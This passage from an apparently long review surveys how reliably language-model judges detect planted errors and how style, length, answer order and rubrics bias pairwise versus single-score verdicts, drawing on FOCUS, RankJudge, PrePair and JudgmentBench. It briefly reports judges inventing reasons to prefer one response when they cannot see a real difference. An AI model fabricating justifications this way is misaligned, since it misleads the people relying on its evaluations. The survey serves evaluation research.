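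The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. The column for all errors is an average across the four kinds of task, weighted by the number of errors planted in each. The single-scoring and pairwise judges explained their verdicts.

| Method | Factual errors missed | All errors missed | Verdict changed on harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided single scoring | 54% | 48% | 29% |
| Single scoring with a rubric | 73% | 67% | 4% |
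| Pairwise comparison | 46% | 56% | 26% |
| Single scoring with a reference answer | 11% | 21% | 37% |

With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo missed nearly three quarters of the factual errors. But it also changed its scores on only 4% of harmless edits, compared with 29% without the rubric, so it was changing scores much less often in general. If all the changes on harmless edits were false alarms, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 23 points without the rubric and 29 with it. If half were false alarms, the difference is 38 points without the rubric and 31 with it. Which condition ranks higher therefore depends on the share of these changes that were false alarms, which is unreported here, as in FOCUS.

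The measure $d'$, which is meant to separate ability from strictness, is higher with the rubric than without it under both assumptions, at 1.3 against 0.6 if all the changes count and 1.6 against 1.1 if half do. This suggests that the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo more lenient and somewhat better at telling flawed responses from sound ones. This evidence is tentative, since a changed score isn't quite the same as a flag.

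The judge was probably lenient partly because the rubric had only three levels, so an error had to be worth a whole level to change the score. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to five levels, the judge caught slightly more errors.

Pairwise comparison did better than unaided scoring on facts but worse on long-form writing, where it missed 77% of the errors and unaided scoring missed 57%. It also missed more errors overall, the opposite of the result in FOCUS. The two tests differ in their judges, tasks and errors, so it is hard to say why the result reversed. But pairwise comparison doesn't always do better, even when the two responses are nearly identical.

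Judges given a reference answer had by far the best hit rate but also the most false alarms. Llama 3 70B was an extreme case. With a reference, it gave a perfect score to only 1% of the responses with factual errors, but it also gave one to only 13% of the harmless edits, so it was marking down nearly everything. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for judging, was too lenient on factual errors. It gave a perfect score to 62% of the responses that contained them, but to only 38% of the harmless edits.

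These tests also use an unusually convenient reference, because the flawed response matches it word for word except at the error. Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating new references that were equally correct but worded or drawn differently. Gemini then missed 19% of the flawed answers instead of 15%, but with images its miss rate fell from 22% to 16%.

### Errors that judges notice but don't penalise

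A judge can describe an error in its explanation without lowering the score. To measure how often this happens, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo search for any mention of a mistake in the explanations from cases where a judge had rated the flawed response as highly as the original. It found some, but most of the missed errors remained undetected. Khan and colleagues did the same with the Gemini judge's explanations in FOCUS and also found only a small improvement.

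Even that improvement may be overstated, because the search counted any reported mistake, not only the planted one. So most of the misses in these tests seem to be real failures to notice the error, and reading the explanations as well as the scores won't reveal many more detections.

The gap between the errors judges mentioned in their explanations and those reflected in their verdicts was wider in single scoring than in pairwise comparison. A judge using a five-point scale can notice the raspberries, decide that they are a detail and give both versions a 4. When it compares the two versions directly, the raspberries are the only difference, so even a trivial error can decide the verdict.

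Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, ran a small Korean test in which an annotator inserted false information into responses that people had rated highly. Three reviewers then looked for the errors, and the researchers kept only the 54 responses in which all three could identify the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each corrupted response by itself on a five-point scale. A manual check of their explanations showed that each model identified the false information in only 9 of the 54 responses.

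GPT-4o and Claude caught large changes far more often than small ones. In 34 responses, the annotator had altered only a word or so, and GPT-4o caught one of these errors while Claude caught none. In the 7 responses where false information ran through a whole paragraph, GPT-4o caught it in 4 and Claude in 6.

In pairwise comparison, with the original beside the corrupted copy, GPT-4o named the error in 26 cases and Claude in 32. This is a large gain, and it can't come from lucky guesses, as a higher rate of correct choices could. Seeing both versions evidently helped the judges find the error. But it also led them to invent reasons for preferring one version, which Son and colleagues found in 13 cases for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude. The judges had to pick a winner, so they had some incentive to make up a difference when they couldn't see the real one.

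The judges chose the sound version less often than their explanations would suggest. GPT-4o picked it 36 times and Claude 37 times. If each judge had chosen correctly whenever it named the error and guessed at random otherwise, the expected totals would have been 40 and 43. Perhaps the judges sometimes named the error but still preferred the corrupted response, or the reasons they invented mostly favored that response. With 54 responses, chance could also explain some of the shortfall.

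Two reward models, which are trained to output a score without any explanation, preferred the sound version in only 43% and 39% of the same pairs. Yet both had done very well on ordinary Korean responses that clearly differed in quality.

### RankJudge: one flaw in a whole conversation

All the pairs so far consist of a response and an altered copy of it. Such pairs are rare in practice, as Son and colleagues point out. These pairs also make the task easier, because the judge can find the words that differ and ignore the rest.

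*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating the two conversations in each test item separately. Both are between a user and an assistant, and both are about the same source document from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. In one conversation, the assistant fails in exactly one turn. The failure is one of seven types, which include contradicting an earlier statement, burying the answer, forgetting an instruction and inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain. In the other conversation, the assistant faces the same difficulty but handles it properly. If the failure is an invented answer, for example, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the document can't answer, and the assistant says so.

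The judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn that contains the failure and the type of failure, and it gets credit only if all three are right. This is pairwise comparison with a fixed list of possible faults, and it is a much stricter test than picking a winner.

Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which treats each test as a match between a judge and a pair. The judge wins if it gets all three parts right. Judges and pairs are rated on the same scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came last with 762. Because chances of success are easier to interpret than ratings, the table shows the chances that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a typical pair of an easy type and of the hardest type.

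| Judge | Assistant invents an answer (849 points) | Assistant fails to ask what an ambiguous question means (1,525 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,959) | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1,510) | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (762) | 38% | 1% |

An invented answer is easy to check against the document. A failure to ask for clarification is harder because nothing in the turn has to be false, and the judge must notice that the question had another meaning. (The ratings leave out 118 pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed.)

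The weaker judges overused one of the seven types, "evasion", which the weakest judge chose too often by 42 percentage points. This is another case of judges relying on a stock objection, and a test that recorded only the preferred conversation would have hidden it. Requiring judges to name the type hardly affected their ranking. When Tang and colleagues asked only for the right conversation and turn, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original.

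Each judge also graded the conversations from 100 of the pairs one at a time, giving each a score from 1 to 10 and saying whether it was flawed. The resulting ranking of the judges had a correlation of 0.81 with the pairwise ranking. On average, Gemini scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. A strong judge can therefore tell good conversations from flawed ones without seeing them together. The results don't show which format detects more failures, because they consist of rankings and score gaps rather than hit and false-alarm rates.

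RankJudge also suggests that planting errors by machine can favor the model that generated the test. GPT-5.5 generated and checked the conversations, and it came second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated a smaller set instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini came first both times. In FOCUS, Gemini wrote the answers and planted the errors, and it was also the strongest pairwise judge, so some of its lead there may come from having generated the test.

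Some failures are also much easier to plant than others. The final test included 140 of 171 attempts at an unnecessary refusal, but only 30 of 174 attempts at a disorganised answer. If the generator shuffled the content too little, the answer was still clear, and if it shuffled too much, the answer lost facts and became a different type of failure. The mix of errors in a planted test, which affects the overall hit rate, therefore depends partly on which errors a generator can produce cleanly.

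The labels can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or didn't match the intended failure. These were concentrated among the pairs that were hardest for the judges, so they removed the hardest 5% from the test. Some of a strong judge's apparent misses are likely to be labeling errors.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Khan and colleagues ran judges at low, medium and high reasoning settings to test whether more reasoning helps them find errors. In single scoring with dimensions and rubrics, judges missed fewer errors in answers when they reasoned more, but on images the medium setting did best. In pairwise comparison with dimensions and rules, more reasoning generally made the results worse for both answers and images.

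They had no access to the reasoning and don't claim to know why. The way they count misses may explain it. A judge that thinks for longer may find faults in both versions and rate both unacceptable, or it may treat a small error as unimportant and call a tie. Either answer counts as a miss, even if the judge detected the planted error.

In RankJudge, the amount of text a judge produced did not predict its rating well. Gemini used about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) per pair and GPT-5.5 about 900, while many middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how using more tokens would affect any one model's rating.

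Claude Opus 4.7 used only about 550 tokens per pair and did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of thinking, whereas Opus 4.6 had a fixed budget, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the newer model commits to a verdict too early. They tried four new prompts, including one for step-by-step reasoning and one for an explicit comparison of the candidates. Opus 4.7 didn't match Opus 4.6 with any of them, which suggests that switching to a better judge is more likely to help than prompting a weaker one to think harder.

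## How style, length and order affect pairwise comparison

When a planted error is the only difference between two responses, showing them together draws the judge's attention to it. Ordinary responses differ in many other ways, and any of those differences can decide the choice instead. Suppose the response with 14 °C sounds confident and the one with 4 °C sounds hesitant. A judge that reads both sees a contrast in tone that it would not see if it read only one, and it may choose based on tone even if the prompt asks only about accuracy.

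Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, liken pairwise comparison to a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, although Bob has stronger technical skills. If the two speak equally well, seeing both helps the interviewer decide who is better suited to the job. By this reasoning, pairwise comparison should do worst when the weaker response is superficially more appealing.

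### Distracted evaluation

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call the effect distracted evaluation. Let $y$ be a response to the task $x$, and let $p$ be the criterion that the judge has to apply. Adding a feature $f$ that is irrelevant to $p$ turns $y$ into $y_f$. If $R$ is the judge's verdict, the evaluation is distracted when

$$R(y\mid x,p)\neq R(y_f\mid x,p)\quad\text{although}\quad p(y)=p(y_f)$$

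Tripathi and colleagues tested three such features. Assertive rewrites sound confident and authoritative, prolix ones use denser and more complex language, and sycophantic ones are extremely polite and accommodating. The researchers told the rewriting model not to change facts or figures and to keep any mistakes. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

One dataset was MT-Bench, the 80 questions from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, with answers by six chatbots. For each pair of answers, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which one the judge preferred, then restyled the other and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the restyled answer.

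The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts. Each combines a question with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The original and restyled responses both followed all three instructions, and the judge had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, single scoring | Ties, pairwise | Ties, single scoring |
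|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 9% | 2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 9% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 10% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 9% | 7% | 88% |

On average, preferences flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of single-scoring cases. The large judges flipped about as often as the small ones. The pairwise judges almost never declared a tie between equal responses, although the prompt allowed it and included an instruction to ignore length.

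### What the stable scores mean

The tie results are good evidence against pairwise comparison, because a program confirmed that the responses were equal on the criterion. They are weaker evidence for single scoring, in which the judges scored each response from 1 to 7 without a rubric. A judge that gave nearly every response a 6 would produce many ties and very few flips but would be useless for finding errors.

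The scoring method adds to this doubt. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigned to it. Two averages would almost never be identical, so they were presumably rounded before ties were counted. Rounding would hide small shifts in the score.

Their leaderboard experiment raises the same suspicion. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. The three climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the single-scoring ranking changed less. But the three lowest under single scoring included GPT-4, which was probably the strongest of the six, so the single scores may be stable but still poor measures of quality.

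In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues paired responses that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions with responses that followed them all. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B mostly ranked these pairs correctly with both pairwise comparison and single scoring, especially when the faulty response broke more instructions. After the faulty responses were rewritten to sound assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for those that broke one or two instructions, while single scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The single scores did respond to real faults, so insensitivity can't explain the whole difference between the methods.

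This evidence covers only two judges, one change of style, and faults that a program can detect. Ignoring a formatting instruction is also a much bigger fault than getting one figure wrong. In the tests with planted errors, judges that scored a single response without aids often missed wrong details, so a judge could ignore a confident tone and still give the 14 °C response full marks.

It is also unclear whether stronger judges score this consistently. The four open judges gave different scores to only 7–15% of the equal pairs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score on 57% of the harmless edits to answers in FOCUS. The edits and the scoring differ, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 9% figure to current judges.

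Nobody seems to have repeated the full test on the strongest judges of 2026. *The Coin Flip Judge?* comes closest, and its judges also named winners despite nearly equal scores. It didn't manipulate style, so it supports the finding about ties but not the one about flips.

### The comparative trap and PrePair

Jeong and colleagues compared single scoring with pairwise comparison on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it. In single scoring, the judge scored each response separately, and the response with the higher score won. Both methods therefore chose between the same two responses, so the format gave pairwise comparison no advantage. On the adversarial pairs, the prompts for both methods contained the same general rules, such as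 putting instruction-following first, but no rubric for the task.

The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human verdict. PrePair is the remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose.

| Judge | Adversarial, single | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, PrePair | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% |
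| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Single scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the adversarial pairs, by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 with GPT-4o, or six pairs out of 319. Pairwise comparison's disadvantage may therefore be much smaller with strong judges, at least on this kind of item.

On ordinary pairs, these four judges all did better with pairwise comparison than with single scoring. (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did better with single scoring on both sets.) Some of the gap probably comes from coarse scores, because two equal whole-number scores counted as a tie even when people had preferred one response. When Jeong and colleagues used finer scores and no ties on 358 pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench, the gap was much smaller, with GPT-4o getting 94% right in pairwise comparison and 90% with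 single scoring.

They also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on the adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response it chose. In the tests with planted errors, by contrast, most misses occurred because the judge did not detect the error at all. A judge can therefore identify a flaw and still prefer the response for its other qualities.

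PrePair tries to prevent this by delaying the comparison:

1. The judge explains how good the first response is, without seeing the second.
2. It does the same for the second response, without seeing the first.
3. It sees both responses with both explanations and picks the better one.

In one task, the instruction was to generate an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response described a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list because it was broader. With PrePair, it first noted that the list went beyond the single example requested and then chose the response about the vacuum cleaner.

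PrePair raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs for all six judges tested, by 11 percentage points on average. The paper's main figure, 24%, is the average relative gain, which counts a rise from 36% to 54% as 50%. GPT-4o judged only one more adversarial pair correctly. On the ordinary pairs, PrePair made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points each.

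Writing the two explanations in separate calls seems to matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 54% right under PrePair, but only 38% when it wrote both explanations in a single call with both responses in view. An evaluator can limit the number of extra calls by storing each explanation and reusing it whenever that response appears in another pair.

### Length

A preference for longer responses is hard to interpret because a longer response may contain more information. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. They then had the models revise their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer one won 57%. The revisions could also have changed what the summaries covered, so bias may not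 explain the whole drop.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations better. One test compares a response with an expanded version that is no better, and another compares a complete response with a truncated one. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the expanded version by 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. All four nearly always chose the complete response over the truncated one. So three of the judges favoured length itself, even though they could distinguish complete responses from truncated ones.

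Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much less evidence of length bias. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

That is oddly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer. The measure may be missing part of the effect, so the result isn't strong evidence that length no longer matters. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, because they used only one prompt and turned off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering.

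Features other than length and tone also distract AI judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

### Order

The flip rate for order is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. It limits how accurate a judge can be. If one response in each pair really is better, a judge that names a different winner after the swap is right in exactly one of the two orders. With a flip rate of $r$, average accuracy over both orders can't exceed

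$$1-\frac{r}{2}$$

In Zarei and colleagues' study of summaries, the flip rate without a tie option ran from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A flip rate of 53% would cap accuracy at about 73%. These were hard comparisons, though, between summaries of similar length and content, and in some pairs neither summary may have been better.

The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An evaluator who tried only one layout could easily conclude that the judge always favours the same position.

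GPT-4o-mini's order bias also changes direction between studies. The model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but it leaned towards the second in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it leaned towards the second of two summaries. In the same test, which showed the summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed much less order bias.

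Norman and colleagues found lower flip rates on more varied tasks. The median judge flipped on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

They also measured net order bias, the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the first position. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4 and GPT-5.4 at 8. A judge can flip often and still have no net bias if its flips favor the first and second positions equally. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal order effects, since Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but had the largest net bias.

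The difference between net bias and flip rate matters when comparing AI judges with people. No More Marking, which runs comparative judging of pupils' writing for schools, reports that human judges chose the script on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions. That is a net bias of 1 percentage point, which is worse than Claude Opus 4.6's and better than GPT-5.4's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 23% of its verdicts on children's stories when the order changed, but that is a flip rate and can't be compared directly with the human figure.

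Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether 13 AI judges changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The judges were inconsistent on 7–28% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and on 25–57% when one model had written all the answers. For human judges the figures were 14.5% and 33.2%. But different people judged the two orders, so the human rates include ordinary disagreement between judges, and a single person would probably be more consistent.

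Adding a tie option by itself increased disagreement between the two orders in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often but frequently called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, so its total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, even though it hardly ever called a tie.

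Allowing ties worked better when the judge also analyzed the summaries in writing before comparing them, much as in PrePair. Zarei and colleagues tested this with separate verdicts on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%, but much of the improvement came from judges calling a tie in both orders, which they did for 51–67% of pairs. They named the same winner in both orders for only 9–29% of pairs.

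(Rubric grading has an order bias of its own, in which the position of a score option in the list affects how often the judge picks it, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found.)

### Preference cycles

If different features decide different comparisons, a judge's choices may not fit any ranking. The judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B sounds more confident, and C to A because C is longer. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, whichever response is best.

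In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found non-transitive judgments, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, on 4–8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and on 21–23% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models being compared were of similar quality. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 8% of samples with Llama 3 70B and 11% with the 8B version.

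More recent results suggest that order bias causes many of these cycles. Zarei and colleagues looked only at trios of summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of those trios contained a cycle. However, this filter kept only 15–46% of the trios, depending on the judge and layout, and may have removed the ones most likely to contain cycles.

The figures from Feng and colleagues fit this explanation. Each of their questions had six answers, which make 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. They counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closely matched answers, the average was 4.1. But its two verdicts conflicted on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each conflict requires at least one change. Conflicts between the two orders therefore account for nearly all of the 4.1. The same calculation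 leaves less than one extra change per question for each of the other 12 judges. (A conflicting pair can be settled either way, so it could still conceal a cycle.)

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges use different standards for different pairs. They tested this by having the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question, which cut inconsistent pairs by 16%. Shifting standards may therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

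Cycles on individual tasks have little effect on a ranking of whole models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both orders and all the instructions. But when they compared every model with a single baseline, the ranking depended on which baseline they chose, so they recommend comparing all the models with one another.

Single scores can't form cycles because numbers always have an order, but that doesn't make the scores more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also led to more cycles.

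## Tests against expert judgement and known answers

Style, length and order can sway a pairwise verdict, but they might do little harm if most verdicts still agreed with experts, or with the right answers where a task has them. JudgmentBench tests agreement with experts. According to Yang and colleagues, it was the first public dataset in which one group of highly trained experts used both rubric grading and pairwise comparison on the same tasks.

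### How JudgmentBench worked

The 30 tasks come from the legal AI company Harvey. They include redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for jury selection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses. To vary their quality, Yang and colleagues told it how well to do on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Each prompt set all six to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate"). Claude wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

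The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one response from each level and either graded all three against an expert-written rubric or compared them in three pairs, without the rubric and with no option to declare a tie. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

The main measure for individual judgements is the win rate, which is how often the higher-level response wins when responses from two levels are compared. In rubric grading, the response with the higher score wins and a tie counts as half a win, so neither method gains an advantage from its format.

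| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric grading |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Pairwise comparison did better than rubric grading on every measure and took less than half the time. The difference in accuracy looks much larger by rank correlation than by win rate. By rank correlation, pairwise comparison was almost perfect and rubrics were nearly useless. By win rate, a lawyer comparing two responses picked the intended one two times in three, while the intended response got the higher rubric score slightly more than half the time.

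### Why the rank correlations are so far apart

For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements before calculating the rank correlation. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pairwise choices and averaged the rubric scores, then checked whether each method ranked the three levels in the intended order.

On an average task, 17 lawyers compared the three levels. Suppose each of them has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level and they judge independently. The chance that a majority picks the higher level is then

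$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k}\approx 93\%$$

The same calculation with 54.2% gives only 64%. Pooling amplifies a clear lean much more than a slight one, so a gap of 13 percentage points grows to 29. The published results are close to what this simple model predicts, although rubric grading averages scores rather than counting votes.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric grading | Gap |
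|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements in the intended order | 67% | 54% | 13 points |
| Pooled results in the intended order | 91% | 57% | 34 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The last step widens the gap again because a rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. It is also coarse with only three levels, since swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

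Pooling can help single scores just as much. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

Pooling removes the noise of individual graders but leaves whatever they have in common. As more lawyers are added, average rubric scores settle on the order the rubric rewards, even if that isn't the intended order. Pooled preferences likewise settle on whatever most lawyers prefer, including length if most of them prefer longer responses. The 67% figure is more relevant to someone who will get a single verdict on a single pair.

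The lawyers also often disagreed about which level was better. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66% of the time, though they mostly saw different versions of the responses, which would lower this figure. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice matched the intended order least often, at 56% in pairwise comparison and 51% with rubrics. Either long experience doesn't help with this task, or what Claude writes when asked for excellence isn't quite what senior lawyers value.

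### The AI judges

Yang and colleagues gave the same evaluations to eight AI judges. All eight had higher win rates in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, including three that are not in the table (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2).

| Judge | Win rate, pairwise | Win rate, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 53% |
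| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 43% |
| Lawyers | 67% | 54% |

When comparing pairs, three of these judges matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. With the rubric, four of the five matched it less than 50% of the time, which is odd because random scoring would get 50%.

GPT-5.4's scores show how this happened. As in PRBench, the rubrics can both award and deduct points. Here, they deduct points each time certain faults occur.

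| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The points awarded rise with the intended level, but the deductions rise faster, so the excellent responses end up with the lowest total. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, the share of pooled comparisons in the intended order rose from an average of 37% to 71%. GPT-5.4's pairwise choices also average 71% on this measure. At least for this judge, then, the deductions account for the whole advantage of pairwise comparison once the judgements are pooled. (For the lawyers, removing them raised the average only from 57% to 60%.)

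This matters a lot for error detection, because deductions are the part of the rubric that deals with faults. The excellent responses were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so they had more room for mistakes, and GPT-5.4 deducted about 1.6 times as many points from them. If those mistakes were real, the rubric worked correctly and the study counted that against it, because the intended order takes no account of errors. But the deductions could also have been false alarms, and the win rates don't show which happened without an independent list of the errors in each response.

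A high pairwise win rate is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 by 10 percentage points, which would be surprising if the win rate measured legal skill. Yang and colleagues predicted each judge's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The smaller model may have come closer to the intended order partly because it relied more on these features.

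### Depth, length and errors

None of the six dimensions measures whether the response is true. Even "precision" means engaging with the exact wording of a document instead of paraphrasing it. A memo that analyses the wrong clause in great depth could count as "excellent", while a brief, entirely correct one could count as only "intermediate". JudgmentBench therefore measures how well each method recovers differences in depth and thoroughness, so a method could score well while missing every factual mistake.

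Even this is hard to establish, because the response from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge that always picked the longer response would have beaten every lawyer and every AI judge. The lawyers clearly didn't do that, and the size of the difference in length had no clear effect on their choices.

To test the effect of length more directly, Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which they kept the excellent responses and had Claude write longer versions of the weaker ones. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the new version was about 1,400, which would reverse the 400-word gap. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgements on pairs they had already seen in their original form. The win rate of the excellent responses fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

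To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues split it into a part $L$ that reverses when the lengths reverse and a part $Q$ that stays the same:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L$$

Solving these gives $L$ = 13.3 points and $Q$ = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

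The win rate estimated from the model is 57% when length is balanced. This is slightly above the 54% for rubric grading, though the two figures come from different sets of judgements. A fair comparison would also need rubric scores for the new versions, since a rubric that rewards completeness may favour longer responses too.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. The second assumption is doubtful. When a model has to write 1,400 words instead of 600, it may add useful analysis, and lawyers who prefer the longer version for that reason aren't showing a bias. So the 66% is the share associated with length, and an unknown part of it may reflect real quality.

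### Would other rubrics have done better?

The result for rubric grading applies only to the rubrics the lawyers received, which had between 2 and 26 criteria. Most criteria did little to distinguish between levels of response quality. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate responses one criterion at a time, 75% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent response got more points in 14% and fewer in 11%.

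The criteria still had some relevance. In five of the rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. But a criterion for whether a memo mentions a filing deadline can't separate three memos that all mention it, however much they differ in depth. Nagl objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what rubrics capture. On this view, the test relied on a kind of difference that rubrics are bad at measuring. Nagl also objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

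Nagl also objects that the prompt raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. Yang and colleagues partly answered this by generating responses with a mix of strengths and weaknesses, which GPT-5.4 judged in 1,500 pairs. Its win rates were 58% in pairwise comparison and 45% with the rubric, about the same gap as before. The lawyers didn't judge the mixed responses, and Claude had still been told to produce all the differences.

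### Law exams

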